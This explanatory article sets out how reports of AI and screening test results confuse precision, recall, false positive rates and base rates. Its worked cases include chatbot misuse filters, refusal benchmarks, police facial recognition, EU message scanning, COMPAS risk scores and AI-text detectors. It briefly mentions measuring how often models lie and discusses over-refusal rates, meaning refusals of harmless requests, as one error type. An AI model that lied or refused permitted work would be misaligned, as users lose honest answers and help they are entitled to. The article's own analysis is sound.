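# How reports of AI test results mislead about error rates and base rates

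## What do precision, recall and the base rate each measure?

Tests of AI systems produce rates. A company reports the share of dangerous requests that its chatbot refused, a police force the share of face-recognition alerts that pointed to the wrong person, and a research group the share of test runs in which a model lied. Each rate is one count of cases divided by another, and it means little without its denominator. A news story or a policy paper can easily repeat the percentage and leave out the denominator. It can also apply a rate from a test set, where the developers may have deliberately made half the cases dangerous, to ordinary use, where perhaps one case in ten thousand is dangerous.

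The arithmetic for handling such numbers is older than AI and uses only multiplication and division. Weather forecasters faced the same problem in the 1880s, doctors in the 1950s and computer-security researchers in the 1990s.

### Four outcomes and six rates

A hypothetical misuse filter reads conversations with a chatbot and flags those in which the user seeks help with something dangerous, such as building a weapon. It flags 99% of dangerous conversations and only 1% of harmless ones. Suppose it reads 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Each conversation falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is dangerous and whether the filter flags it.

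| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 (true positives) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 (false negative, or miss) | 989,901 (true negatives) | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

All the common rates come from this table, and they differ in which total goes below the line.

| Rate | What it divides | Result for the filter |
|---|---|---|
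| Base rate | dangerous conversations by all conversations | 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | flagged dangerous conversations by all dangerous ones | 99 / 100 = 99% |
| False positive rate | flagged harmless conversations by all harmless ones | 9,999 / 999,900 = 1% |
| Precision | flagged dangerous conversations by all flagged ones | 99 / 10,098 = 1% |
| False discovery rate | flagged harmless conversations by all flagged ones | 9,999 / 10,098 = 99% |
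| Accuracy | correctly sorted conversations by all conversations | 990,000 / 1,000,000 = 99% |

So the filter catches 99% of dangerous conversations, 99% of its alarms are false, and it classifies 99% of all conversations correctly. An engineer who wants to know how many dangerous conversations the filter misses needs its recall. A moderator who has received an alarm, or a user who has lost an account because of one, needs its precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

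### What "positive" means

A "positive" is a case that a test flags, whether the flagged thing is welcome or unwelcome. "False positive" therefore means different things in different kinds of AI tests.

In a test of refusals, each case is a request, and the model flags a request as harmful by refusing it. A false positive is a refusal of a harmless request (an over-refusal), and a false negative is an answer to a harmful one. Whether a refusal counts as a success depends on the request, so *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 language models on prompts from biological research, keeps a separate set of 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. It leaves these out of the analysis of its 141 main prompts.

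In a test of dangerous capabilities, each case is a whole model. Evaluators give the model tasks, such as biology questions, and flag it if it solves them. A false positive is a model that solves the tasks but could not help anyone do harm. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that such errors are to be expected, because a model that can answer biology questions cannot necessarily help a non-expert make a bioweapon. Confusingly, a model "passes" this kind of test by showing the ability that worries people. A false positive may lead to needless restrictions on the model, while a false negative may lead to the release of a dangerous one.

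### How the base rate sets precision

Three numbers determine precision, and *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of phishing websites, states the relation:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The numerator of precision is the share of all cases that are both dangerous and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. For the misuse filter, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.0001, or 0.000099, and the share added in the denominator is 0.01 × 0.9999, or 0.009999. Precision is therefore 0.000099 / 0.010098, or just under 1%.

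Now put the same filter on a test set of 10,000 conversations, half of them dangerous. It flags 4,950 of the 5,000 dangerous conversations and 50 of the 5,000 harmless ones, so 99% of its alarms are right. Nothing about the program has changed. With recall and the false positive rate fixed, precision always falls as the base rate falls:

| Dangerous conversations | Share of alarms that are right |
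|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The break-even point comes at a base rate of 1 in 100, which equals the false positive rate, and this is close to a general rule. In *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (Significance, 2025), Robert Matthews points out that even a test that catches every real event needs a false positive rate below the base rate if most of its alarms are to be genuine. He applies this to earthquakes. The chance that a major one strikes a given city in a given week is far below 1%, so a warning sign would need an even lower false positive rate to justify an evacuation, and nothing known about rock under stress makes that plausible. In computer security, Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that the false alarm rate is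 what limits a detector of break-ins. With the misuse filter, for example, perfect recall would add one true alarm to the existing 99, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 5,000 false ones.

Matthews's medical example is breast-cancer screening with 85% recall, a 10% false positive rate and a base rate of 0.5%. Of 1,000 women, 5 have cancer, and the test finds about 4 of them but also produces roughly 100 false positives. A woman with a positive result therefore has about a 4% chance of having cancer. People find this hard to believe, and Matthews notes that even senior physicians can get it wrong when they have all the figures.

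Such a test can still be useful. Matthews divides recall by the false positive rate to get the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds. This ratio is 8.5 for the screening test and 99 for the misuse filter. An alarm from the filter raises the probability that a conversation is dangerous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100, which is too low to justify closing an account but high enough to justify a second look. If a second check were as good as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 98 dangerous conversations and 100 harmless ones, so about half of its alarms would be right. The assumption of independence is doubtful, since two filters may well flag the same harmless chemistry lesson.

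The base rate also depends on who gets tested. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes a hypothetical blood test that never misses a disease affecting 1 person in 1,000 and gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. For someone picked at random, a positive result means about a 9% chance of illness. The disease is far more common among patients who come to a clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever, so for them the same result means a much higher chance of illness. The base rate likewise differs between a filter that runs on every conversation and an identical one that runs only on accounts already under suspicion.

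Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested how well a commercial service, Tuteliq Detect, finds fraud, bullying and similar harms in messages. The software company ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study. About half the test messages were harmful, all of them synthetic. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access), recall was 92.5%, the false positive rate 4.3% and precision 95.7%. If only 1 message in 100 were harmful, precision would be about 18% with the same recall and false positive rate.

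Even that correction assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same on the platform as in the test, which may not be true. In Tuzhykov's data, the service flagged 95.1% of harmful messages written by perpetrators but only 63.6% of reports by bystanders, so a platform where most reports come from bystanders would have much lower recall than the average suggests. The false positives came from harmless messages that resembled harmful ones. The service flagged 5.8% of the harmless messages made by minimal edits to a harmful one, but none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. A platform where most messages are everyday conversation might therefore get fewer false alarms than the test predicts.

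### Why accuracy flatters a test for rare events

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. When danger is rare, almost all correct decisions consist of leaving harmless things alone. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 999,900 of the million conversations, an accuracy of 99.99%, even though it would miss all 100 dangerous ones. The misuse filter's accuracy is lower, at 99%. In its guide to these measures for developers, Google advises against using accuracy where one class of cases is much rarer than the other.

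In the best-known example, from 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts for regions of the United States, each either "tornado" or "no tornado", and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of them were accurate. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, from the Australian weather-research body CAWCR, gives the full table. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He missed another 23 tornadoes. His overall accuracy was 96.6%, but a critic pointed out that he could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

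Finley's forecasts still had some value, since he correctly predicted slightly more than half of the 51 tornadoes. Their weakness was false alarms, which can be measured in two ways. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were false, a false discovery rate of 72%. Those 72 false alarms were also 2.6% of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado, which is the false positive rate. Meteorologists call the 72% the "false alarm ratio" and the 2.6% the "false alarm rate", and they mix the terms up. *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009) corrects an earlier article in which the same group of meteorologists had used the wrong term. It also reports that 10 of 26 peer-reviewed articles using either phrase did not follow the accepted definitions. Reporters working from press releases are probably even more likely to confuse the two measures.

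### Moving the threshold

Most detectors compute a score for each case, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Google explains that raising the threshold tends to reduce false positives and increase misses, and lowering it does the opposite.

Suppose the operators of the misuse filter raise its threshold until it flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, and recall drops to 80%. The filter now catches 80 dangerous conversations, misses 20 and raises about 100 false alarms, so 44% of its alarms are correct. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether avoiding some 9,900 false alarms matters more than missing 19 more dangerous conversations, which statistics cannot settle. The Signal Corps made a judgment of this kind about its tornado forecasts. According to *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, a history by the US National Weather Service, a general ended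 them in 1887 because he believed they would eventually do more harm than the tornadoes.

AI companies make the same choice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the classifiers guarding its Claude Fable 5.1 model a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger hacking skills, and accepted that they would still block some harmless or borderline uses. A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. In Tuzhykov's test of messages about gambling harm, every harmful English message got a higher risk score than every harmless one, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught all the harmful messages in that set without flagging any harmless ones.

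Because of this trade-off, readers can learn very little from one error rate alone. Anyone can reach 100% recall by flagging everything. For defences against fraudulent video calls, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends publishing the share of attacks prevented together with the share of legitimate calls that pass undisturbed. Some chatbot evaluations cover both kinds of error. XSTest, a test of over-refusal, includes 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Anthropic reported both how often Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones.

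### What a small test can rule out

The rates so far either describe invented conversations or treat a test's result as exact. A real test samples a limited number of cases, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true rates compatible with the result. The usual level is 95%, which means that if someone repeated the sampling many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true rate (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*).

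For example, on 4 of 328 test prompts (1.2%), Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, gave a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, so the true rate could be about a quarter of the measured rate or about two and a half times it. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but published only the number of prompts with a bad response. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is closer to what users would encounter.

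The textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval takes the measured rate p from n cases and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works for thousands of cases but is unreliable for small tests. When p is 0% or 100%, the interval has zero width, so 20 correct answers out of 20 would imply that the model never errs. At other rates, the interval from a small test is still too narrow. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives, such as the Wilson interval, that give reasonable results near zero.

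When a safety test ends with no failures, a simple rule estimates how high the true failure rate could still be. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero. After 50 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%; after 300, about 1%. Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used AI safety test set of 520 prompts. A model that produces no harmful output on it could still have a true rate as high as 0.57%, which would mean 5,700 harmful outputs over a million similar prompts. A model that fails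 once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520.

A result of zero false alarms needs the same caution. Tuzhykov found none among the English messages on romance scams, so precision on the test set was 100%. But the set contained fewer than 120 harmless messages of that kind, and the Wilson interval for the false positive rate reaches 3.2%. If the true rate were 3.2%, recall were at the bottom of its interval and 1 message in 100 were harmful, only about a fifth of the alarms would be correct. This is the pessimistic end of the range and precision is probably higher, but the test was too small to tell.

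The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that handles one version will tend to handle the others. By Kaur's figures, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 similar prompts cuts the information in a test to about 29% of what its size suggests, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 150 independent ones. An expert who tries a hundred attacks in a row, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. The bound also covers only requests like those in the test, so a clean result sets no limit on failures in use without some further reason to think that real users ask similar things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns, about its own results, that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

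### Four common confusions

Most misreported test results involve at least one of these:

- Recall told as precision. "The filter detects 99% of dangerous conversations" turns into "99% of the people it flags are dangerous", when the figure is 1%.
- The false positive rate told as the false discovery rate. "It flags 1% of harmless conversations" turns into "1% of its alarms are false". The swap also runs the other way and makes a test sound far worse than it is.
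- A test-set rate told as a rate in use, such as the 99% precision that the filter reaches only when half of all conversations are dangerous.
- One error reported without the other. A headline about blocked attacks leaves out the harmless requests blocked along with them, and a headline about false alarms leaves out what the system caught.

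## How can one screening system be called almost always wrong and almost always right?

Police in Britain have used live facial recognition since 2016. Cameras film people on streets and in stations, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. When a face is similar enough to a photograph, the software alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. For years campaigners said about nine alerts in ten were false, while police put the error rate at a small fraction of one percent. Both sides counted false alerts but divided them by different totals.

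### The campaigners' figure and the police figure

The civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch divides false alerts by all alerts, which gives the false discovery rate. In 2018 its figures for South Wales Police were 2,451 false matches out of 2,685 alerts, or 91%. By May 2023 the total was 2,825 out of 3,140, or 90%, and the group put the rate for London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) at about 85%. The Met instead divided false alerts by all the faces its cameras had scanned, and reported a rate of 1 in 6,000, or 0.017%. That is close to the false positive rate, because almost nobody who walks past a police camera is on a watchlist.

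At Oxford Circus in February 2020, the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one correct one. The system was wrong 87.5% of the time by the campaigners' method, which divides false alerts by all alerts, and 0.081% of the time by the police method, which divides them by all faces scanned.

Someone who is not wanted and plans to walk past the cameras needs the second figure, the chance of a false alert for each passer-by. An officer who has just received an alert needs the first, as does a court judging whether an alert alone justifies holding somebody. Big Brother Watch objects that the police figure ignores correct alerts. A deployment that scanned 100,000 people and produced 17 false alerts and no correct ones could still report an error rate of 0.017%. The objection is sound, but the campaigners' figure ignores the size of the crowd. It would be the same whether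 the seven people wrongly flagged came from a crowd of 8,600 or of 8 million.

Big Brother Watch's London figure of 84.7% does not match the counts given in the same paragraph, 150 false matches out of 175, which is 85.7%. It does match the group's table of deployments, which adds up to 150 false matches and 27 correct ones, or 150 out of 177. The total of 175 is probably out of date, since the last deployment in the table, at the coronation of Charles III in May 2023, added exactly two correct matches.

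A bigger problem is that the table pools seven years of data. Of the 150 false matches, 95 came from the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival. Between January 2022 and May 2023, the Met recorded 16 correct alerts and 3 false ones, so about one in six was false. Nineteen alerts is a small sample, and Big Brother Watch says that police recorded some matches as correct without checking them. Still, "85% of matches have been false" was true of the past but no longer described the system in use.

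*UK Police's Facial Recognition Systems Are Wrong Up To 98%*, a Tom's Hardware article on the 2018 figures, confused two error rates. It explained that a detector can have "a high false positive rate" in real use, then gave the police forces' shares of wrong matches as an example. The Met's 98% was a false discovery rate, since 102 of its 104 matches were false. A false positive rate of 98% would mean that the cameras flagged nearly everyone who walked by. The article also described the 2,451 people wrongly matched in South Wales as all the people whose faces the system had analysed, and gave 15 arrests as 0.005% of matches, when 15 out of 2,685 is 0.56%. Its average of 95% wrong matches appears to be the midpoint between the two forces' percentages. Pooling the matches gives 92%, because South Wales had about 26 times as many matches as the Met.

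The wording can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. South West Londoner reported that the Met's "rate of false alerts", meaning the share of alerts that were false, fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. The police officially use the nearly identical term "false alert rate" for the share of scanned faces that triggered a false alert, which was 0.081% at Oxford Circus in 2020.

### The same software in two crowds

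In February 2026 the British Transport Police began a facial recognition trial at London stations. By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false positive rate, measured against all faces scanned, was about 0.0003%, but the false discovery rate, measured against alerts, was 100% because the only alert was false. In August, when the total had passed half a million faces with still only the one alert, the group's director spoke of a "100% fail rate" (Big Brother Watch, 2026).

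The Met ran a pilot in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. Over 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and there was again one false alert. But officers made 173 arrests, and the force praised the technology's "exceptional accuracy" in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Both forces buy their software from the Japanese company NEC. Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial* reports this for the British Transport Police, and Garbett's (2026) *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* reports it for the Met.

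| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Correct alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, February 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 1 | 0.081% | 87.5% |
| London stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.0003% | 100% |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | about 173 or more | 0.0002% | under 1% |

The Croydon row is based on the assumption that each arrest followed a correct alert. If so, false alerts were about equally rare in both places, yet nearly every alert in Croydon was right and the only one at the stations was wrong. The most likely explanation is a difference in base rates. In Croydon the police chose a crime hotspot and a watchlist broad enough to include people who had breached court conditions. The British Transport Police said in EC1 Echo's *Londoners wary of live facial recognition rollout* that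 they had deliberately set a high bar for the offenders they were looking for. Few people meet such a bar, and perhaps none of them walked past.

A share computed from one alert is also weak evidence about the next one. The 95% Wilson interval for zero correct alerts out of one runs from 0% to 79%, so the rail data are compatible with a system whose alerts are usually right. The false positive rate is based on far more observations, with one error in half a million faces, and even the top of its interval is only about 1 in 90,000.

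None of this makes the rail trial a success. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported in September that the trial had cost £320,000 without leading directly to an arrest. A system that rarely flags innocent people can still be a poor use of money if it finds nobody, and neither error rate measures whether it is worth the money. In August, British Transport Police had extended the trial to November and into Underground stations, according to its *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

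The same argument has since arisen over a five-month police trial in Western Australia. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) relays a Guardian report that police counted nine incorrect alerts in 1,380,882 scans and announced an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes the method. Police also reported 122 arrests, contact with 146 registered sex offenders and 10 people located for welfare checks. If these were 278 separate correct alerts, then nine of 287 alerts, or about 3%, were wrong. That is still a low share, but roughly 5,000 times the announced figure.

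### Official definitions and the missing half

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, recognises two measures of accuracy. Its "false alert rate" is the number of people not on the watchlist who set off an alert, divided by everyone who passes through the area the cameras cover. This denominator follows an international standard for testing biometric systems. *Terminology* (College of Policing, 2022) gives the example of one wrong alert for every 1,000 passers-by, or 0.1%. The other measure, the "true recognition rate", is recall. The College does not list the false discovery rate as a measure of accuracy, although it is the one that matters to a person whom officers have just stopped.

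The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) suggests keeping the false alert rate at or below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. In a crowd of three million, that limit would allow 3,000 false alerts. The Met now does far better. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The ten false ones were 0.5% of alerts and, with over three million faces scanned, about 0.0003% of faces. The Met's system is now rarely wrong by either measure, and the old claim that most of its matches are false no longer holds. If it had produced 3,000 false alerts, the limit in the guidance, alongside the same 2,067 correct ones, 59% of its alerts would have been wrong.

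Recall is harder to measure. The police know how many alerts they received, but they don't know how many people on the watchlist walked past without setting one off. The 2,067 correct alerts could be for nearly everyone on the watchlist who walked past, or for half of them. To find out, the College says, a force has to put known people, such as police staff, on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd.

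The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video from such an exercise to test a rival to the NEC system. In 2022, 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in all. At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the Corsight software recognised them 89% of the time. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the laboratory expects one false alert for every 5,700 people not on it.

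Suppose 100,000 people pass such a system. If 100 of them are on the watchlist, it should give about 89 correct alerts and 18 false ones, so 84% of its alerts are right. If only 10 are on the list, it should still give about 18 false alerts but only 9 correct ones, so 34% of its alerts are right.

Both of the laboratory's estimates have weaknesses. The figure of 1 in 5,700 comes from just seven false alerts, involving three people, in a test with a watchlist of 180,000. The laboratory divided the result by ten, reasonably assuming that false alerts grow in proportion to the list. The 89% comes from volunteers who had agreed not to look down at their phones and whose watchlist photographs were taken the same day. A wanted person with a ten-year-old custody photograph and a reason to avoid cameras is probably harder to recognise.

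A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, as with the misuse filter. Raising the Corsight threshold from 45 to 60 cut the expected false alert rate from 1 in 830 to 1 in 20,000, while recall fell from 94% to 87%. The lower recall is worth accepting when most passers-by are innocent, and the College warns forces against concentrating too much on recall.

If the rail cameras also had 89% recall, they would have about a 1% chance of missing both of two watchlisted people who walked past separately. Zero correct alerts would then mean that at most one or two such people had come through. But without volunteers in the crowd, nobody can tell whether the cameras failed to recognise wanted people or none walked past.

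### What counts as a correct alert

A correct alert means that the person is on the watchlist, not that the police have grounds for an arrest. The Met's 2,077 alerts led to 962 arrests, and Big Brother Watch (2025) stressed that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology, counts 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom officers stopped without taking further action. Those 925 people should not be counted as false positives, because some watchlists include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop only to check that they are keeping to their conditions. But someone who hears that 99.5% of alerts are correct could easily think that 99.5% of stops catch a criminal.

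In an earlier study, the share of correct matches depended on whether the count included alerts that officers dismissed or could not follow up. For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six Met deployments from inside the control room. Of the 42 analysable matches, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and tried to stop 26 people, 4 of whom disappeared into the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 found 8 correct matches and 14 wrong ones. This means 19% of all 42 matches were "verifiably correct", compared with 36% of the 22 completed stops. The remaining 81% of matches were not necessarily all false, because the four people lost in the crowd were never identified. If officers were right to dismiss the 16 matches, the false discovery rate was between 71% and 81%.

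The Met's main reply to critics is that officers check every alert and that no one has ever been arrested because of a false one. But a false alert can cause harm without an arrest. South West Londoner reports that officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes after a false alert, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. Thompson challenged the Met in court with Big Brother Watch's support. According to a motion in London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the High Court has since found the Met's policy compatible with human rights law.

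Measuring racial bias requires yet another denominator. Eight of the Met's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved Black people, a proportion Big Brother Watch called disturbing. The Met replied, in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Because the 80% is a share of false alerts, it doesn't show whether the software errs more often with Black faces. To find that out, one would need to divide each group's false alerts by the number of people in that group who walked past, and also know who was on the watchlists.

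Even ten cases provide some evidence. The 95% interval for eight out of ten runs from 49% to 94%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result unless around half the people scanned were Black. The laboratory test of the Corsight software also gives some reason for concern about this kind of system. At a very lenient threshold and with the list of 180,000, the software wrongly flagged 7% of Black volunteers' passes and 0.3% of white volunteers' passes. At the stricter operational threshold, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable. However, with only seven false alerts in total, the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

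### Scanning private messages in the European Union

The dispute over searching private messages for child sexual abuse material has the same structure, with far larger numbers. A temporary EU law of 2021 allowed messaging companies to scan voluntarily, and a 2024 extension kept it in force until 3 April 2026. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan. The European Parliament's November 2023 position limited these orders to people or groups under suspicion. The member states' governments agreed in November 2025 on a version that would keep scanning voluntary.

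The Commission's 2022 impact assessment gave accuracy figures for three kinds of software, mostly supplied by the organisations that make it. For PhotoDNA, a Microsoft program that recognises copies of known illegal images, it put false positives at no more than 1 in 50 billion. For new images, it cited Thorn, an American non-profit whose classifier could find 80% of the illegal images in a data set at 99.9% precision. For grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, Microsoft reported an "accuracy" of 88%. The Commission explained that 12 of every 100 flagged conversations would turn out on review to be harmless, so this "accuracy" was also precision.

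The figure of 99.9% is the most likely of the three to mislead, because precision depends on the data set as well as the program. Suppose half the images in Thorn's data set were illegal. Precision of 99.9% and recall of 80% would then imply a false positive rate of 0.08%. If the same classifier checked a billion private images, of which 1,000 were illegal, it would find 800 of them and also flag about 800,000 legal ones, so only about one alert in a thousand would be right. Both the half and the 1,000 are assumptions, and the true figures might give a better result. But no one can predict the classifier's precision on a messaging service from the 99.9% alone.

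Opponents of scanning cite police statistics instead. In 2024, Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the American clearing house to which companies send suspected material. The police office classed 106,353 of them, or 52%, as relevant under German criminal law. Opponents often treat the other 48% as the scanners' error rate.

The 48% is a share of the reports that reached the police, and the software's own false discovery rate could be higher or lower. Some of those reports covered material that users had reported or that companies had found outside private messages, and company staff had already removed some of the software's mistakes. A report may also be irrelevant in Germany even though the software worked as designed, for example if the image is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany.

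Irish figures separate these possibilities better. The national police told the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that of 4,192 reports in 2020, 852 (20%) contained confirmed abuse material and 471 (11%) were false positives, such as pictures of children playing on a beach. The remaining 68% were neither. From the same police count, an opponent of scanning could say that 80% of the reports contained no confirmed abuse material, and a supporter could say that only 11% were false alarms.

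Neither country's figures give a false positive rate, because calculating one requires the number of harmless messages scanned. The figures don't measure recall either. In a 2023 review of the temporary law, the Commission concluded that the available data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate.

### When two groups have different base rates

In the cases so far, each side could have published the other's figure as well, which would have made the dispute clearer. A controversy over a risk score in American courts was harder to resolve, because the two sides wanted to equalise different rates and it was mathematically impossible to equalise both.

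COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased against Black people. They obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new offence within two years. If a score of 5 or more counts as a positive, their data give these results:

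| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. Northpointe's researchers answered that the right comparison was precision, the share of people with high scores who reoffend. A judge who saw a high score could expect about a six in ten chance that the defendant would reoffend, whatever the defendant's race.

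ProPublica's table gave figures of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants under the label "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend". Many readers must have taken this to mean that 44.9% of the Black defendants labelled higher risk did not reoffend. The share was actually 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the misreading also reverses the order of the two groups.

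Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the two comparisons pull apart. For any group with base rate p,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

The identity follows from counting. Recall times the number of people who reoffend gives the number of true positives. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) / precision gives the number of false positives, and dividing the result by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. The factor p / (1 − p) is the ratio of people who reoffend to those who do not. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the test produces no false positives.

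Suppose a score predicts reoffending with 60% precision and 60% recall in two groups of 1,000 people, whose base rates of reoffending are 50% and 20%. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The score flags 300 of them and 200 of the 500 who do not, so its false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, it flags 120 of the 200 who reoffend and 80 of the 800 who do not, so its false positive rate is 10%.

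Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 10% as well would allow only 50 false positives. If recall stays at 60%, precision rises to 86%, so a high score no longer implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups. If precision stays at 60%, the score can flag only 75 of the 500 who reoffend, and recall drops to 15%. So precision and the false positive rate can both be equal across the groups only if the score misses a far larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other.

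In Broward County, the odds of reoffending were 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and recall was 1.4 times as high. Precision was slightly better for Black defendants, which offset a little of this, so their false positive rate was 1.9 times as high. The scores were already almost equally precise for both groups, so Northpointe could not have removed the gap just by making precision equal.

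The identity means that once base rates differ, a critic can find a disparity in almost any imperfect score, and a vendor can usually point to some rate that is equal. It does not settle who was right or establish that the base rates were fair. The data recorded new charges, and if police watched Black neighbourhoods more closely, they would have caught a larger share of the offences committed there. Part of the gap between 51% and 39% might then reflect policing, and anyone who trained or checked a score on such records would be treating that part as a difference in behaviour.

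## How far can a classifier be trusted on one case, and on a count?

A teacher who uses an AI-text detector to judge whether a student wrote an essay needs high precision, because every false positive is an accusation against an innocent student. A researcher who uses the same detector to estimate how many of a million web pages are AI-written can tolerate many false positives if their rate is known, because the researcher can subtract the expected number of them from the number of flagged pages.

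### Two claims about one detector

In October 2026 The Atlantic published an article by Vauhini Vara about "The Blue Fighter", a short story that had just won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Pangram, a commercial detector with many users in publishing, had classed all of the story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another writer's poem. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the author, Simbarashe Kundizeza, denied using AI and suggested that detection technology is biased. Vara said that Pangram's internal research showed its assessments were rarely wrong (BBC, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026).

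In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) criticised how Pangram presents its research, quoting two case studies from the company's website. In the first, Pangram 4 classed 998 of 1,000 texts by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash model as fully AI-generated, which the company called an accuracy of 99.80%. All the texts were AI-written, so this figure is recall. In the second, Pangram 4 flagged none of the 25,996 human essays in PERSUADE 2.0, a collection of student writing. Bender objected that each case study shows only one kind of error, which a program could avoid by giving every text the same label.

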